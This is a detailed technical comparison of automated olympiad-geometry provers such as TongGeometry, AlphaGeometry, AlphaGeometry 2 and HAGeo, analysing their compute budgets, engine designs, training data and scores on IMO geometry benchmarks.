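| | TongGeometry | AlphaGeometry | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor cores, as Zhang and colleagues count them | 32 | 246 | 7.7 |
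| Time | 38 minutes | 90 minutes | 2.4 |
| Processor time | 20 core-hours | 369 core-hours | 18 |
| Graphics cards | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Graphics-card time | 38 minutes | 360 minutes | 9.5 |

"Less than half the time" describes the smallest of TongGeometry's advantages in the table. On these figures, TongGeometry used about an eighteenth of the processor time and about a tenth of the graphics-card time, so the claim understates the result.

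Comparing core-hours is also fairer than comparing times, because it sets one maximum against another. DeepMind's researchers calculated how many workers AlphaGeometry needed to meet the limit, so 369 core-hours is roughly what its most demanding solved problem would need. TongGeometry's 20 core-hours is likewise what its slowest problem used.

Both totals assume that every processor is busy the whole time. In practice, some are idle while waiting for a language model to propose the next construction, so the true totals are probably lower. The true ratio could be higher or lower than 18, depending on which program leaves its processors idle more often.

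If DeepMind's CPU workers were as fast as the processor in TongGeometry's desktop, AlphaGeometry's 369 core-hours of work would take about eleven and a half hours on that desktop. This is the most useful way to read the ratio, but it depends on several assumptions about the hardware.

### What could change the ratio

The i9-13900KF has 24 cores, not 32. Eight are fast and sixteen are slower. Each fast core can run two threads, or streams of instructions, at the same time, so the chip can run 32 threads in total. Two threads sharing a core do less work than two separate cores would. TongGeometry's slowest problem took about 15 core-hours, counted by physical core.

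For AlphaGeometry, Trinh and colleagues counted workers, which Zhang and colleagues called cores. The like-for-like ratio is 369 to 15, or about 24, if each worker had a whole core, but it stays at 18 if each had one thread, the unit in which cloud companies usually sell processors.

Processor speed matters too. TongGeometry ran on a fast desktop chip from 2022. The AlphaGeometry paper describes its engine's processors only as standard hardware. If TongGeometry's threads were twice as fast as DeepMind's workers, adjusting for the difference would halve TongGeometry's apparent advantage in processor time.

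The graphics cards also differ in age, since NVIDIA introduced the V100 in 2017 and the RTX 4090 in 2022. The newer card is rated for about five times as many single-precision calculations per second, but its memory bandwidth is only about 12% higher. Either calculation speed or memory bandwidth can limit a language model's speed, depending on how many proposals it generates at once. AlphaGeometry's 360 minutes on V100 cards might therefore correspond to about 70 to 320 minutes on a single RTX 4090. TongGeometry's 38 minutes is still less, even though each of its two models is almost nine times the size of AlphaGeometry's. It can use larger models within that time because it generates far fewer proposals.

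The two maximum times also cover different sets of problems. TongGeometry's covers all 30, while AlphaGeometry's apparently covers only the 25 it solved. If TongGeometry's slowest problem is one that AlphaGeometry didn't solve, TongGeometry's advantage on the 25 shared problems is larger than the table suggests.

The comparison leaves out AlphaGeometry's five failures, which would have taken a lot of computing time. A failed search has to try every diagram it is allowed to, which is up to 230,432 for AlphaGeometry. At 43 seconds each, this would take about 2,750 core-hours, or more than 1,800 workers for 90 minutes. With 246 workers, the 90 minutes would run out during the fourth of the search's 16 steps.

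How the engines were programmed could matter more than any of this. Both groups wrote theirs in Python, a convenient but slow language. HAGeo's engine is about 24 times as fast as AlphaGeometry's, Seed-Geometry's is roughly 100 times as fast as TongGeometry's, and Chervonyi and colleagues made DeepMind's own engine more than 300 times as fast for AlphaGeometry 2. Each of these speedups is larger than the ratio of 18. If AlphaGeometry's engine had been 24 times as fast, its most demanding problem would have taken about 15 core-hours, less than TongGeometry's 20. The ratio therefore can't show that TongGeometry's search method is 18 times as efficient, because part of the difference may come from how each group wrote its engine.

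### AlphaGeometry's cost on a desktop

AlphaGeometry solves 14 of the problems with its engine alone, in seconds or minutes on one core, so the 90-minute figure does not measure its speed on them.

DeepMind's two-step search, which still solved 21 problems, gives a rough estimate for most of the others. At 43 seconds for each of up to 1,056 diagrams, the search would take less than 13 core-hours per problem, or about 24 minutes on 32 cores. A cut-down AlphaGeometry might therefore solve each of those 21 problems on a machine like TongGeometry's in less time than TongGeometry took on its slowest problem.

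That estimate is approximate because the engine's running time varies widely between diagrams. The log in DeepMind's documentation shows that the engine took about 37 seconds on Problem 1 of the 2000 IMO. On the theorem about a triangle's altitudes, which involves only four points, it ran out of new facts in less than a fiftieth of a second. If a difficult problem needs two minutes per diagram, the two-step search takes over an hour on 32 cores. Two threads sharing a core would slow it down further.

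TongGeometry's advantage on a desktop is probably largest on the other nine problems, which the two-step search doesn't solve. On the easier problems, the two programs may take similar amounts of time, and either could be faster.

### What the training data cost

None of these figures include the computation used to generate the problems on which both groups trained their language models. For that step, Zhang and colleagues claim in both the preprint and the abstract of the journal article that TongGeometry found its theorems within the same computational budget as the existing state of the art, which in the preprint means AlphaGeometry.

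By the published figures, the two systems used similar amounts of processor time. For AlphaGeometry, Trinh and colleagues used 100,000 CPU workers for 72 hours, or 7.2 million worker-hours. For TongGeometry, Zhang and colleagues used about a tenth as many processors for ten times as long. Their 10,368 cores ran for 30 days, or 7.46 million core-hours, which is 4% more.

The two groups got very different amounts of data for this effort, and how different depends on what counts as a problem. TongGeometry's total of 6.7 billion counts every goal separately. AlphaGeometry's examples also include a goal, so the comparable figure is its 9 million examples with auxiliary points. By this count, TongGeometry produced about 740 times as many problems.

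TongGeometry has about 71 million combinations of figure and auxiliary points, counting each combination once however many goals it has. AlphaGeometry has at most 9 million, and fewer if some of its examples share a figure and auxiliary points. TongGeometry therefore has at least about eight times as many.

| | AlphaGeometry | TongGeometry |
|---|---|---|
| Processor time | 7.2 million worker-hours | 7.46 million core-hours |
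| Diagrams explored | nearly 1 billion sets of premises | 171 million paths |
| Combinations of figure and auxiliary points | at most 9 million | 70.7 million |
| Problems with auxiliary points, counting every goal | 9 million | 6.69 billion |
| Processor time per combination | at least 48 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Processor time per problem | 48 minutes | 4 seconds |

Both ratios are correct, but the larger one compares the number of training examples and the smaller one compares how varied their figures are. A model can learn from seeing one figure with 95 different goals, since a point that helps to prove one fact may be useless for another. But some goals are probably closely related. For example, the fact that A, D and I lie on one line can appear as AI = DI or as AI = AD, and the second form would add little information.

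AlphaGeometry also used its computing budget to generate 91 million distinct examples without auxiliary points. The table leaves these out, but the first stage of training used them.

TongGeometry was slower per diagram, averaging 157 seconds of processor time on each path, compared with 26 seconds for each of AlphaGeometry's sets of premises. A path involves more work, though, because TongGeometry adds constructions one at a time and examines the figure along the way. It found about two combinations that needed auxiliary points for every three paths. AlphaGeometry got one such example for roughly every 110 sets of premises, partly because many of its examples were duplicates.

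This stage has since become more efficient. *Seed-Prover* reports that Seed-Geometry found over 230 million distinct problems in a little more than seven days. It also reports an eightfold improvement in search efficiency, although the engine is roughly 100 times as fast, so a faster engine evidently doesn't speed up the whole process by the same factor. The same may be true of proof search, so the estimate of 15 core-hours for AlphaGeometry with a faster engine is probably too low.

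The budget comparison covers only the generation of practice problems. It leaves out the training of AlphaGeometry's model, which took 11 million steps on a group of Google's TPU chips. It also leaves out DeepSeek's earlier training of the model that the Beijing group fine-tuned.

### Expensive to prepare, cheap to run

According to the TongGeometry paper's journal abstract, as posted on a co-author's page, the system "requires only consumer-grade computing resources". This is true of solving problems with the finished system, but generating the training data would take almost 27 years on TongGeometry's desktop.

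This is still an advantage for anyone who has the trained models. Generating the data took as much processor time as solving about 370,000 problems at 20 core-hours each, but the developers had to do it only once. A teacher who wanted to check one problem would need a desktop and at most 38 minutes, if the problem were no harder than those in IMO-AG-30.

AlphaGeometry's trained model is public as well, but DeepMind removed the parts of the code that depended on its internal systems. These parts ran the engine on many processors, ran the language model on several graphics cards, and ran both at the same time. DeepMind also removed some speed and memory optimisations to make the code clearer. The published program tries one diagram at a time, so 369 core-hours of work would take more than 15 days.

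DeepMind's own version of AlphaGeometry's engine may therefore have needed less than the 43 seconds that Duan and colleagues measured with another version. If so, the estimates above that rely on the 43 seconds are too high. The figure of 369 core-hours would not change, because it comes from DeepMind's calculation.

### A test on one machine

To settle which program is faster, someone would have to run both on the same computer and publish the time each took on every problem. The maximum time alone is not enough, because it depends only on the slowest problem. With the time for every problem, readers could see how many problems each program had solved after one minute, ten minutes or 90 minutes, and compare the times on the problems that both solved.

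The test would need to run both programs on each of two machines of different sizes. AlphaGeometry's search tries thousands of diagrams at every step and suits a large cluster, while TongGeometry's search ranks its candidates first and suits a desktop. Testing on only one of these machines would favour the program designed for it. The researchers would also have to adjust AlphaGeometry's search to the smaller machine.

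Recording how long the processors and graphics cards were busy would replace the upper bounds of 20 and 369 core-hours with measurements. Running each engine by itself on the same diagrams would then show how much of the difference comes from the engines and how much from the search.

Nobody appears to have published such a test of TongGeometry and AlphaGeometry. The closest is Duan and colleagues' comparison of AlphaGeometry with their own program, HAGeo, on a 64-core machine. They wrote a parallel version of AlphaGeometry's engine and added an A100 graphics card for its language model. The model had up to 90 minutes to propose constructions, and the engine then had another 90 minutes to try them. AlphaGeometry solved 177 of the 409 test problems. HAGeo solved 263 without a graphics card, in a run they considered roughly comparable.

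AlphaGeometry's engine could use at most 96 core-hours per problem in this test, about a quarter of the 369 in DeepMind's calculation. Duan and colleagues limited its search to 7,232 diagrams, 3% of the full number, to fit the machine. At 43 seconds each, these would take 64 cores 81 minutes to process, which is consistent with their remark that the settings come close to the time limit.

The rules of a test can favour one program even when both run on the same machine. Duan and colleagues stopped each engine run after 60 seconds. HAGeo's faster engine would rarely reach that limit, but AlphaGeometry's probably ran out of time on some of its more complicated diagrams, perhaps including some where it would have found a proof.

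*GenesisGeo* uses yet another machine and solves 29 of the 30 IMO problems. It allows each problem up to 60 minutes on 64 cores and eight A100 graphics cards, which is 64 core-hours and eight card-hours. TongGeometry allowed 90 minutes on 32 threads and one card, which is 48 thread-hours and 1.5 card-hours. *GenesisGeo* does not include TongGeometry in its comparison of search budgets.

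## AlphaGeometry 2 and the test on all IMO geometry since 2000

AlphaGeometry 2 solved all 30 problems in IMO-AG-30, as TongGeometry did. It also solved 42 of the 50 items in IMO-AG-50, up from 27 for the first AlphaGeometry. DeepMind's researchers achieved this improvement by extending the formal language, rewriting the engine, training new language models and running several searches at once.

### Sums, moving points and harder figures

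The first AlphaGeometry's language could state that two angles were equal, but not that they added up to 180 degrees. Chervonyi and colleagues added three kinds of statement for equations that add angles, add lengths, or multiply lengths by adding their logarithms. They also added two for finding an unknown angle or ratio, so the program can attempt problems that begin "find the angle".

The new language can also express problems about moving points. For example, the goal `? cyclic a * * * : x` is to prove that point A stays on a fixed circle as point X moves. The asterisks stand for fixed points on that circle that the problem doesn't name. The language has 11 goals of this type. To generate practice problems with them, the program tracks which points each point depends on. For example, if A is the midpoint of BC and D is the midpoint of AC, then D moves only when B or C moves.

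Chervonyi and colleagues also dropped the rule that at most two conditions may define a point, so AlphaGeometry 2 has to find coordinates that satisfy every condition at once. It starts from a rough figure, shifts all the points in small steps that reduce the total error, and then switches to a more precise numerical method. If this fails, it starts again from another rough figure. The method took less than an hour in total to draw 43 of the 44 items that the language can express.

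AlphaGeometry 2's proofs also list facts that the program has checked in the figure, for example that two points are distinct or that two triangles have the same orientation. The first AlphaGeometry relied on some of these checks without listing them, so a reader could not see where a proof depended on the figure.

### Proving that two points are one

The first AlphaGeometry's engine could not accept two points with different names in the same place. Chervonyi and colleagues consider the ability to do so crucial for hard problems.

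In a triangle ABC where AB and AC differ, let line a bisect angle A and let line b be the perpendicular bisector of BC. The two lines meet at X, and the goal is to prove that X lies on the circle through A, B and C. The engine's rules about angles in a circle are no help at first, because they apply only to points already known to be on the circle. The double-point trick gets around this:

1. The language model proposes a new point X′, where line a meets the circle again.
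2. X′ is on the circle by construction, so the engine can use the circle rules. Angle X′BC equals angle X′AC, and angle X′CB equals angle X′AB. Line a bisects angle A, so all four angles are equal.
3. Triangle X′BC has equal angles at B and C. Therefore X′B equals X′C, and X′ lies on line b.
4. X and X′ both lie on a and on b. Two different lines meet at only one point, so X and X′ are the same point.
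5. X′ is on the circle, so X is too.

With this trick, the engine proves that an intersection of line a and the circle is on line b, rather than that the intersection of the two lines is on the circle. In an accurate figure, X and X′ have the same coordinates from the start, so the first engine could not have accepted X′ at step 1.

AlphaGeometry 2 used the trick on a problem from the 2009 IMO shortlist, the list of candidate problems for the contest. I is the centre of the inscribed circle of a triangle ABC, and X, Y and Z are the corresponding centres for the triangles BIC, CIA and AIB. The problem is to prove that if XYZ is equilateral, then ABC is too. The program added 13 points, including the reflection of Z in the line BI, and then proved that this reflection is X. Chervonyi and colleagues had not expected it to solve this problem, because the only solutions they knew of relied on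 computation or on an inequality.

### An engine more than 300 times faster

The first engine tried each rule on every combination of points. In the worst case, its search for similar triangles grew with the eighth power of the number of points, which for 20 points is 25.6 billion. The new engine goes through the points three at a time, so its search grows with the third power, which for 20 points is 8,000. It labels each triangle by its shape, and triangles with the same label are similar.

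The engine finds circles in much the same way. For a point X and a segment AB, it stores the segment together with the angle AXB, and if another point gives the same entry, the four points lie on a circle. The algebraic component reduces each angle or ratio to a standard form using equations the engine has already established, so a match means the engine can prove the quantities equal, not just that they measure the same in the figure.

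Chervonyi and colleagues also rewrote the core computation in C++. They timed the old and new engines on 25 IMO problems that neither could solve without added points, repeating the test 50 times on a 64-core processor. The average time fell from 1,180 seconds to 3.4 seconds, a factor of 342.

These times are presumably totals for the 25 problems, which would make the averages 47 seconds and 0.14 seconds per problem. The 47-second average is close to the 43 seconds that Duan and colleagues measured on other hardware. This makes it less likely that DeepMind's own copy of the first engine was much faster than the public one.

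The new engine could cut the first AlphaGeometry's processor time from 369 core-hours to little more than one. TongGeometry uses 20 core-hours, so it could lose its advantage in processor time. It would keep its advantage in graphics-card time, because a faster engine does not speed up the language model.

In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) described AlphaGeometry 2's engine as two orders of magnitude faster than the original AlphaGeometry's. This was five months before the TongGeometry preprint, so the TongGeometry developers' "less than half the time" refers to a program whose engine DeepMind had already replaced.

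Other groups have since built fast engines of the same type. *Aristotle* (2025) describes Yuclid, an open-source engine that is up to 500 times as fast as the first AlphaGeometry's. Yuclid first uses the figure to find every case where a rule's conditions and conclusion are numerically true, then tries to prove only those, so it doesn't waste time on combinations of points that could never satisfy the rule.

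DeepMind's faster engine alone solved 15 problems in IMO-AG-30, only one more than its predecessor. TongGeometry's engine, written in Python, solved 18.

### What the models see and the searches share

The new language models use Google's Gemini architecture and come in several sizes, including one with 3.3 billion parameters. DeepMind trained them on about 300 million theorems in a single stage, after using two for the first AlphaGeometry.

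The models also receive more information about each problem. The first AlphaGeometry's model saw only the problem statement. In AlphaGeometry 2, the engine runs before the model proposes anything and supplies three lists:

- facts that the engine can prove from the problem as stated
- further facts that it could prove if the goal were true
- further facts that are true in the figure, although the engine can't derive them either way

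The last two lists show the model which facts the engine hasn't proved. For example, if four points lie on a circle in the figure but the engine can't prove it, a construction that lets the engine prove it might be useful.

With one language model and one search, AlphaGeometry 2 solved 27 of the 50 problems after only 250 training steps, or 64,000 examples. This equals the first AlphaGeometry's final score, so training data was not the main constraint, and the new engine and domain language must have contributed much of that score.

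AlphaGeometry 2 runs several beam searches in parallel, with different models and settings, whereas the first AlphaGeometry ran only one. One kind of search adds a single point at a time, and another lets the model propose several at once. A third makes the model try different types of construction equally often, such as points on a line and points on a circle. Some searches keep 64 partial solutions at each step for ten steps, while others keep 512 for four steps.

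When a search adds a point and still fails to reach the goal, it saves what the engine proved. It shares only facts about the original figure, because the other searches may not have the added point. In the earlier example with the midpoint D, one search might add J and K and prove that A, D and I lie on one line. Every other search could then use that fact without adding J or K. If the problem needs two separate ideas, a different search can find each one.

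Chervonyi and colleagues also trained some models to take an image of the figure as input along with the text. By themselves, these models solved no more IMO problems than the text-only models, but they proposed slightly different points and improved the combined result when used together with them.

### Results on 30 and 50 items

The first two columns of figures below come from the results table by Chervonyi and colleagues, who took TongGeometry's scores from its preprint. The last column is the difference between those two columns.

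| | IMO-AG-30 | IMO-AG-50 | The other 20 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry, engine alone | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| AlphaGeometry 2, engine alone | 15 | 16 | 1 |
| TongGeometry, engine alone | 18 | no entry | – |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 | 27 | 2 |
| Average gold medallist | 25.9 | 40.9 | 15.0 |
| AlphaGeometry 2, one search | 28 | 38 | 10 |
| TongGeometry without its value model | 28 | no entry | – |
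| AlphaGeometry 2, full system | 30 | 42 | 12 |
| TongGeometry, full system | 30 | no entry | – |

AlphaGeometry 2 solved 38 of the 50 items when it ran a single search, as the first AlphaGeometry did. The new language, engine and models therefore account for 11 of the 15 items it gained over its predecessor, and running several searches accounts for the other four. The wider language was essential because the first AlphaGeometry's language could express only 33 of the items.

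On IMO-AG-30, AlphaGeometry 2 with one search and TongGeometry without its value model each solved 28 of the 30 problems. DeepMind solved the last two by running more searches, while the Beijing group added the value model to guide a single search, a method better suited to a desktop computer.

AlphaGeometry 2's narrow lead over the gold medallists depends on the older, easier part of the test (last column). AlphaGeometry 2 is 4.1 items ahead of them on IMO-AG-30 but 3.0 behind on the other 20 items. Its language can't express six of those 20, and it solved 12 of the remaining 14.

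### The eight items it missed

| IMO problem | What contestants must prove | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 2001, Problem 1 | Two angles add up to less than 90 degrees | Inequality |
| 2002, Problem 6 | A sum over n circles stays within a limit | Inequality, any number of circles |
| 2003, Problem 3 | A hexagon with certain lengths has six equal angles | The usual proof needs an inequality |
| 2006, Problem 1 | AP is at least as long as AI | Inequality |
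| 2006, Problem 6 | Triangles on a polygon's sides have at least twice its area | Inequality, any number of sides |
| 2018, Problem 6 | Two angles inside a quadrilateral add up to 180 degrees | No proof found |
| 2020, Problem 6 | A line can separate n points with a certain gap | Inequality, any number of points |
| 2023, Problem 6 | Three circles pass through the same two points | No proof found |

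AlphaGeometry 2 attempted only the 2018 and 2023 problems. Chervonyi and colleagues explain that these problems involve advanced techniques that the engine lacks, such as inversion, which turns a figure inside out through a circle. A program could in theory solve the problems without these techniques, but it would have to add more points and write a longer proof.

The other six are harder to fix. Chervonyi and colleagues list dozens of rules about inequalities that an engine might use, including rules about which side of a line a point is on, but they did not add them to the program.

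### TongGeometry's missing score

TongGeometry has no score on IMO-AG-50 because its preprint came out before DeepMind published that set, and nobody appears to have tested the system on it since. TongGeometry would score at least 31, because it solved the 30 problems in the smaller set and Problem 4 of 2024.

The Beijing group's journal article gives the closest result, with 33 solved of the 43 IMO geometry problems the group counted. DeepMind split five problems into two items each, so 33 problems correspond to at most 38 items. A score of 38 would match AlphaGeometry 2 with one search and fall four short of the full system. The estimate is rough because DeepMind counted 45 problems and the two lists may differ in other ways, but it suggests that the tie on IMO-AG-30 would not hold on the larger set.

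### Why the 19 seconds do not settle which is faster

Google DeepMind reports that AlphaGeometry 2 solved Problem 4 of the 2024 IMO in 19 seconds. Chervonyi and colleagues give the time as within 30 seconds. Joseph Myers, who chaired that year's problem selection committee, gave the proof full marks. AlphaProof needed two to three days for each of the three problems it solved at the same contest, according to Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*.

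AlphaGeometry 2's 19 seconds and TongGeometry's 38 minutes aren't directly comparable, because the 19 seconds is for one problem and the 38 minutes is TongGeometry's slowest time on a set of 30 that doesn't include it. That one problem was also not especially hard for programs. HAGeo, which uses no language model, also solved it within 20 seconds, and Duan and colleagues rate the problem's difficulty at 2.5, below the IMO-AG-30 average of 2.85.

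Missing hardware details are a bigger obstacle. AlphaGeometry 2's language models ran on TPUs, Google's AI chips. Chervonyi and colleagues name the version but not the number used, which they say depended on model size. They also don't report the number of searches, the number of processors running the engine, or the maximum time for either test set. Without these figures, readers cannot convert the 19 seconds into core-hours or card-hours.

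The engine may account for only a modest share of the compute. With the best settings that Chervonyi and colleagues found, a single search runs the engine at most 16,384 times. At 0.14 seconds per run, this would take about 40 minutes on one core, or little more than a minute on 32, although added points would slow it down. The compute used by the language models and by all the other searches is unknown.

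DeepMind's code release contains the Python version of the engine and 27 translated IMO problems with their solutions. It leaves out the trained models and the code for the full search, which depend on Google's internal systems. Outsiders can therefore time the engine but not the full prover, and no outside timing of the full prover appears to exist.

The same caution applies to the 2025 IMO geometry problem. AlphaGeometry 2 solved it in 20 seconds, starting from the ordinary wording. Seed-Geometry, from the Chinese company ByteDance, took two seconds, but a person had already translated the problem into formal language.

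### Later scores of 43 and 44

ByteDance's own paper, *Seed-Prover*, confirms that Seed-Geometry solved 43 of the 50 items. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2026) report in *Achieving Olympia-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* that InternGeometry, a system from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and several universities, later solved 44.

| System | Score | Solved, but missed by AlphaGeometry 2 | Missed, but solved by AlphaGeometry 2 |
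|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-Geometry | 43 | 2006 Problem 1, 2018 Problem 6, 2023 Problem 6 | 2001 Problem 5, half of 2009 Problem 4 |
| InternGeometry | 44 | 2018 Problem 6, 2023 Problem 6 | none |

The differences are too small to rank the three systems confidently. The two problems Seed-Geometry failed to solve both require finding the size of an angle, and its developers suggest that AlphaGeometry 2's algebra gave it an advantage on these problems.

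Seed-Geometry's lead of one item also depends on Problem 1 of 2006, which asks for a proof that AP is at least as long as AI. The usual solution first proves that P lies on the circle through B, I and C. The centre of that circle is on the line AI, so I is the point of the relevant arc closest to A, and the inequality follows. An engine that cannot handle inequalities could prove the first step but not the second. *Seed-Prover* marks the problem as solved without explaining how Seed-Geometry represented the inequality. If Seed-Geometry proved only that P lies on the circle, a stricter count would put it level with AlphaGeometry 2 at 42.

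*Seed-Prover* also reports that Seed-Geometry solved 22 of 39 hard problems from the IMO shortlists, compared with 19 for AlphaGeometry 2. But AlphaGeometry 2 has no published result for ten of the 39, and Seed-Geometry solved at least three of those ten. On the 29 problems with results for both systems, Seed-Geometry therefore solved at most 19, no more than AlphaGeometry 2.

InternGeometry solved all 44 problems that AlphaGeometry 2's language can express and missed the six that it can't. It works differently from the other two systems. A general reasoning model with 32 billion parameters writes out its reasoning in ordinary language, then either adds a point to the diagram or proposes an intermediate fact for the engine to prove. It uses the engine's output to choose its next step, for up to 200 steps. When Zhao and colleagues let the model add points but not propose intermediate facts,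 its score fell from 44 to 35.

Its proof of Problem 6 from 2018 uses angle chasing and basic theorems, while most human solvers used inversion, trigonometry or complex numbers. This supports DeepMind's remark that a program could solve such problems without advanced techniques. However, the developers had helped the system by adding several common theorems to its engine.

Zhao and colleagues trained InternGeometry on 13,000 examples, compared with 300 million for AlphaGeometry 2. About 7,000 came from existing problems that they had translated into formal language. The program generated the other 6,000 during reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. It made the problems harder when the model was solving more than half of them and easier when the model was solving fewer.

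The ratio of about 23,000 to one overstates how much less data InternGeometry needed. Its examples are much longer, and when Zhao and colleagues count tokens instead, the ratio is about 500 to one. Neither figure includes the reasoning model's earlier training, which had already given it considerable mathematical ability. AlphaGeometry 2 also reached most of its score before using all of its data, solving 27 problems after training on 64,000 examples.

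InternGeometry has a small training set but uses a lot of computation when it solves problems. Its score of 44 allows 256 attempts at each problem and counts a problem as solved if the engine accepts a proof from any attempt. An average attempt generates about 90,000 tokens, so 256 attempts would generate roughly 23 million. Zhao and colleagues could not compare the total computation with AlphaGeometry 2's because DeepMind has not disclosed that figure.

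*MechGeo* (2026) reports that a more recent system proved all 43 past IMO geometry problems in its test set, using the general-purpose proof language Lean. This test set is different from DeepMind's 50 items. The system translated and proved 29 of the problems by itself, and proved the other 14 after experts corrected its translations. It also solved the geometry problem from the 2026 IMO directly from the ordinary wording.

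## Provers without a trained network, and general language models, on the same problems

Duan and colleagues' prover, HAGeo, solved 28 of the 30 problems in IMO-AG-30 without a neural network. When it chose its auxiliary points at random, it still solved 25, as many as DeepMind announced for AlphaGeometry. Wu's method, a technique from the 1970s, solves half of the set without adding any points. A trained language model is therefore only one of several ways to score high on these problems.

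### Geometry as polynomial equations

Wu's method, named after the Chinese mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün, gives every point coordinates and turns the problem into algebra. The theorem about a triangle's altitudes is a small example. Place B at (0, 0), C at (c, 0) and A at (a, h), and let (x, y) be H, the point where the altitudes from B and C meet. The given facts become two equations:

- BH is perpendicular to AC: x(c − a) − yh = 0
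- CH is perpendicular to AB: (x − c)a + yh = 0

BC is horizontal, so AH is perpendicular to it if A and H have the same first coordinate. We therefore need to show that x − a = 0. Adding the two equations gives c(x − a) = 0, so x = a unless c = 0, which would make B and C the same point.

The algebra proves this theorem without the extra points D and E that a deductive engine needed. The calculation also gives the exception, c = 0. Sinha and colleagues count this as a strength of Wu's method, because geometry problems rarely state such degenerate cases.

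An olympiad problem gives many more equations, often with squares and higher powers. The method rearranges them so that each one introduces a single new unknown. It then divides the polynomial for the goal by each equation in turn, removing one unknown at a time. If the final remainder is zero, the goal holds outside the degenerate cases.

In theory, this method settles any problem whose conditions and goal are equations, but the polynomials can grow until the computer runs out of memory. The result is also hard to learn from. Zhang and colleagues describe the calculation as mechanical, with steps that have little geometric meaning.

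### Wu's method on a laptop

Trinh and colleagues had reported that Wu's method solved ten of the 30 problems in IMO-AG-30. Sinha and colleagues translated 26 of the problems by hand for Java Geometry Expert, an older program that includes the method, and it solved 15. They could not translate the other four.

The tests ran on a laptop with an AMD Ryzen 7 5800H processor and 16 GB of memory. Fourteen of the solutions took less than five seconds each, and Problem 4 of 2015 took three minutes. On the unsolved problems, the laptop ran out of memory within five minutes, so extra time alone would not have helped.

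Sinha and colleagues then combined the method with AlphaGeometry's DD+AR engine, stopping when either found a proof. With five minutes per problem, the combination solved 21. The engine alone solves 14, so the algebraic method added seven. Either method alone could solve eight of the 21. A score of 21 is between the average scores of bronze and silver medalists.

The later TongGeometry preprint still lists ten solutions for Wu's method and describes AlphaGeometry's engine as a notable improvement on it. By the newer count, Wu's method solves 15 problems, one more than the engine.

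Combining Wu's method with the full AlphaGeometry brought the total to 27. AlphaGeometry had already solved 13 of the 15 problems that Wu's method solved, and no other automatic prover had solved the remaining two at the time. Wu's method solved each of those two on the laptop in less than five seconds. How hard a problem is for a program depends on the method, so AlphaGeometry's failure on these two doesn't mean that solving them required a better-trained network.

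### How HAGeo chooses points

HAGeo uses deduction, as AlphaGeometry does, so it does need auxiliary points. It finds them by measuring an accurate figure. Duan and colleagues start from the idea that a promising point lies on a line or circle that its own definition doesn't put it on. They turn this into five rules:

1. If three or more lines meet at one point, add that point.
2. If a mixture of lines and circles, at least three in all, meets at one point, add that point.
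3. If the midpoint of two points lies on some other line or circle, add the midpoint.
4. If the reflection of one point in another lies on some other line or circle, add the reflection.
5. If the foot of a perpendicular also lies on a second line, add the foot.

The point H from the altitude theorem is an example of the fourth rule, because its reflection in the midpoint of BC always lies on the circle through A, B and C. Duan and colleagues illustrate the second rule with the point where the bisector of angle A, the perpendicular bisector of BC and that circle meet. This is the point X′ that AlphaGeometry 2's language model has to propose in the double-point trick. HAGeo can find it by measurement, and a special rule lets the program define an existing point a second time in this way.

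Measuring a coincidence does not prove it, so the program only adds the point, and the engine must still derive any facts about it. Duan and colleagues argue that measuring needs no new assumptions, since the engine already relies on coordinates.

If the engine can't solve the original problem, HAGeo lists candidate points from these rules, along with some purely random constructions. It picks one at random and adds it, and does this six times before running the engine again. Each attempt starts afresh, without using anything from earlier failures. Duan and colleagues allowed 4,096 attempts on IMO-AG-30. AlphaGeometry's full search can try 56 times as many diagrams.

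HAGeo ran on 64 processor cores without a graphics card. The engine averages 1.75 seconds on the original problems, and at that speed all 4,096 attempts would take about two core-hours. Extra points slow the engine, but the limit of 60 seconds per run keeps the total below 69 core-hours, or a little over an hour on 64 cores.

The 28 problems HAGeo solved include Problem 6 of 2008, one of the two for which Zhang and colleagues say TongGeometry's value model was decisive. HAGeo's proof adds two points, both feet of perpendiculars. The problem can therefore be solved without a value model, although TongGeometry's search may have needed one.

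### What the random result implies

HAGeo's engine solved 15 problems by itself and 25 with randomly chosen points, a gain of ten. AlphaGeometry's language model added 11 to the 14 its engine solved alone. Human-written rules helped less, raising AlphaGeometry's engine to only 18. Duan and colleagues point out that those rules were fixed patterns, such as adding a third midpoint to a figure that already has two. Random choice gives the engine different points on each attempt instead of the same ones every time.

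Many random attempts can make up for a low chance of guessing right. If a random attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of including the right points, at least one of 4,096 attempts will succeed about 98% of the time. If the chance is one in 100,000, that falls to about 4%. A good language model might guess right one time in ten, but on the first kind of problem it would find the proof sooner and hardly improve the score.

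A fast engine seems able to solve most of IMO-AG-30 without guidance. HAGeo's engine solved 25 of the 30 problems this way, and simple geometric rules raised the total to 28. TongGeometry's perfect score shows that its models guide the search well enough for this set, but the set leaves little room to measure how much better than chance they are.

HAGeo's engine is much faster than AlphaGeometry's and also accepts two names for one point, so random points might help AlphaGeometry's engine less. Separating the effect of the random points from that of the engine would require connecting AlphaGeometry's language model to HAGeo's engine, which Duan and colleagues did not do.

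The result also does not cover MO-TG-225, because Duan and colleagues did not try random points on that set. With its models, TongGeometry solved 82 problems there that its engine could not solve alone. Random points might help solve many of those 82 or very few.

### Where guidance starts to matter

Duan and colleagues tested random points on HAGeo-409, a harder problem set they built. They collected more than 2,000 problems from the website Art of Problem Solving and used OpenAI's general language model GPT-4o to translate them into formal language. Fewer than a fifth of the translations passed a numerical check without human help. After correcting other translations by hand, they kept the problems that had a difficulty rating and added about 50 from the platform that supplies the ratings.

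The table shows how many problems each method solved. The numbers in the column headings are the attempts allowed per problem.

| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random, 2,048 | Random, 8,192 | HAGeo, 2,048 | HAGeo, 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 128 | 141 | 149 |
| 3 to 4 | 112 | 44 | 62 | 69 | 87 | 93 |
| 4 to 5 | 71 | 13 | 13 | 18 | 29 | 36 |
| 5 to 6 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
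| 6 to 7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 409 | 177 | 204 | 218 | 263 | 287 |

Random points beat AlphaGeometry here, but AlphaGeometry ran only a small part of its usual search and used a much slower engine. The result therefore doesn't show that its language model guesses worse than chance.

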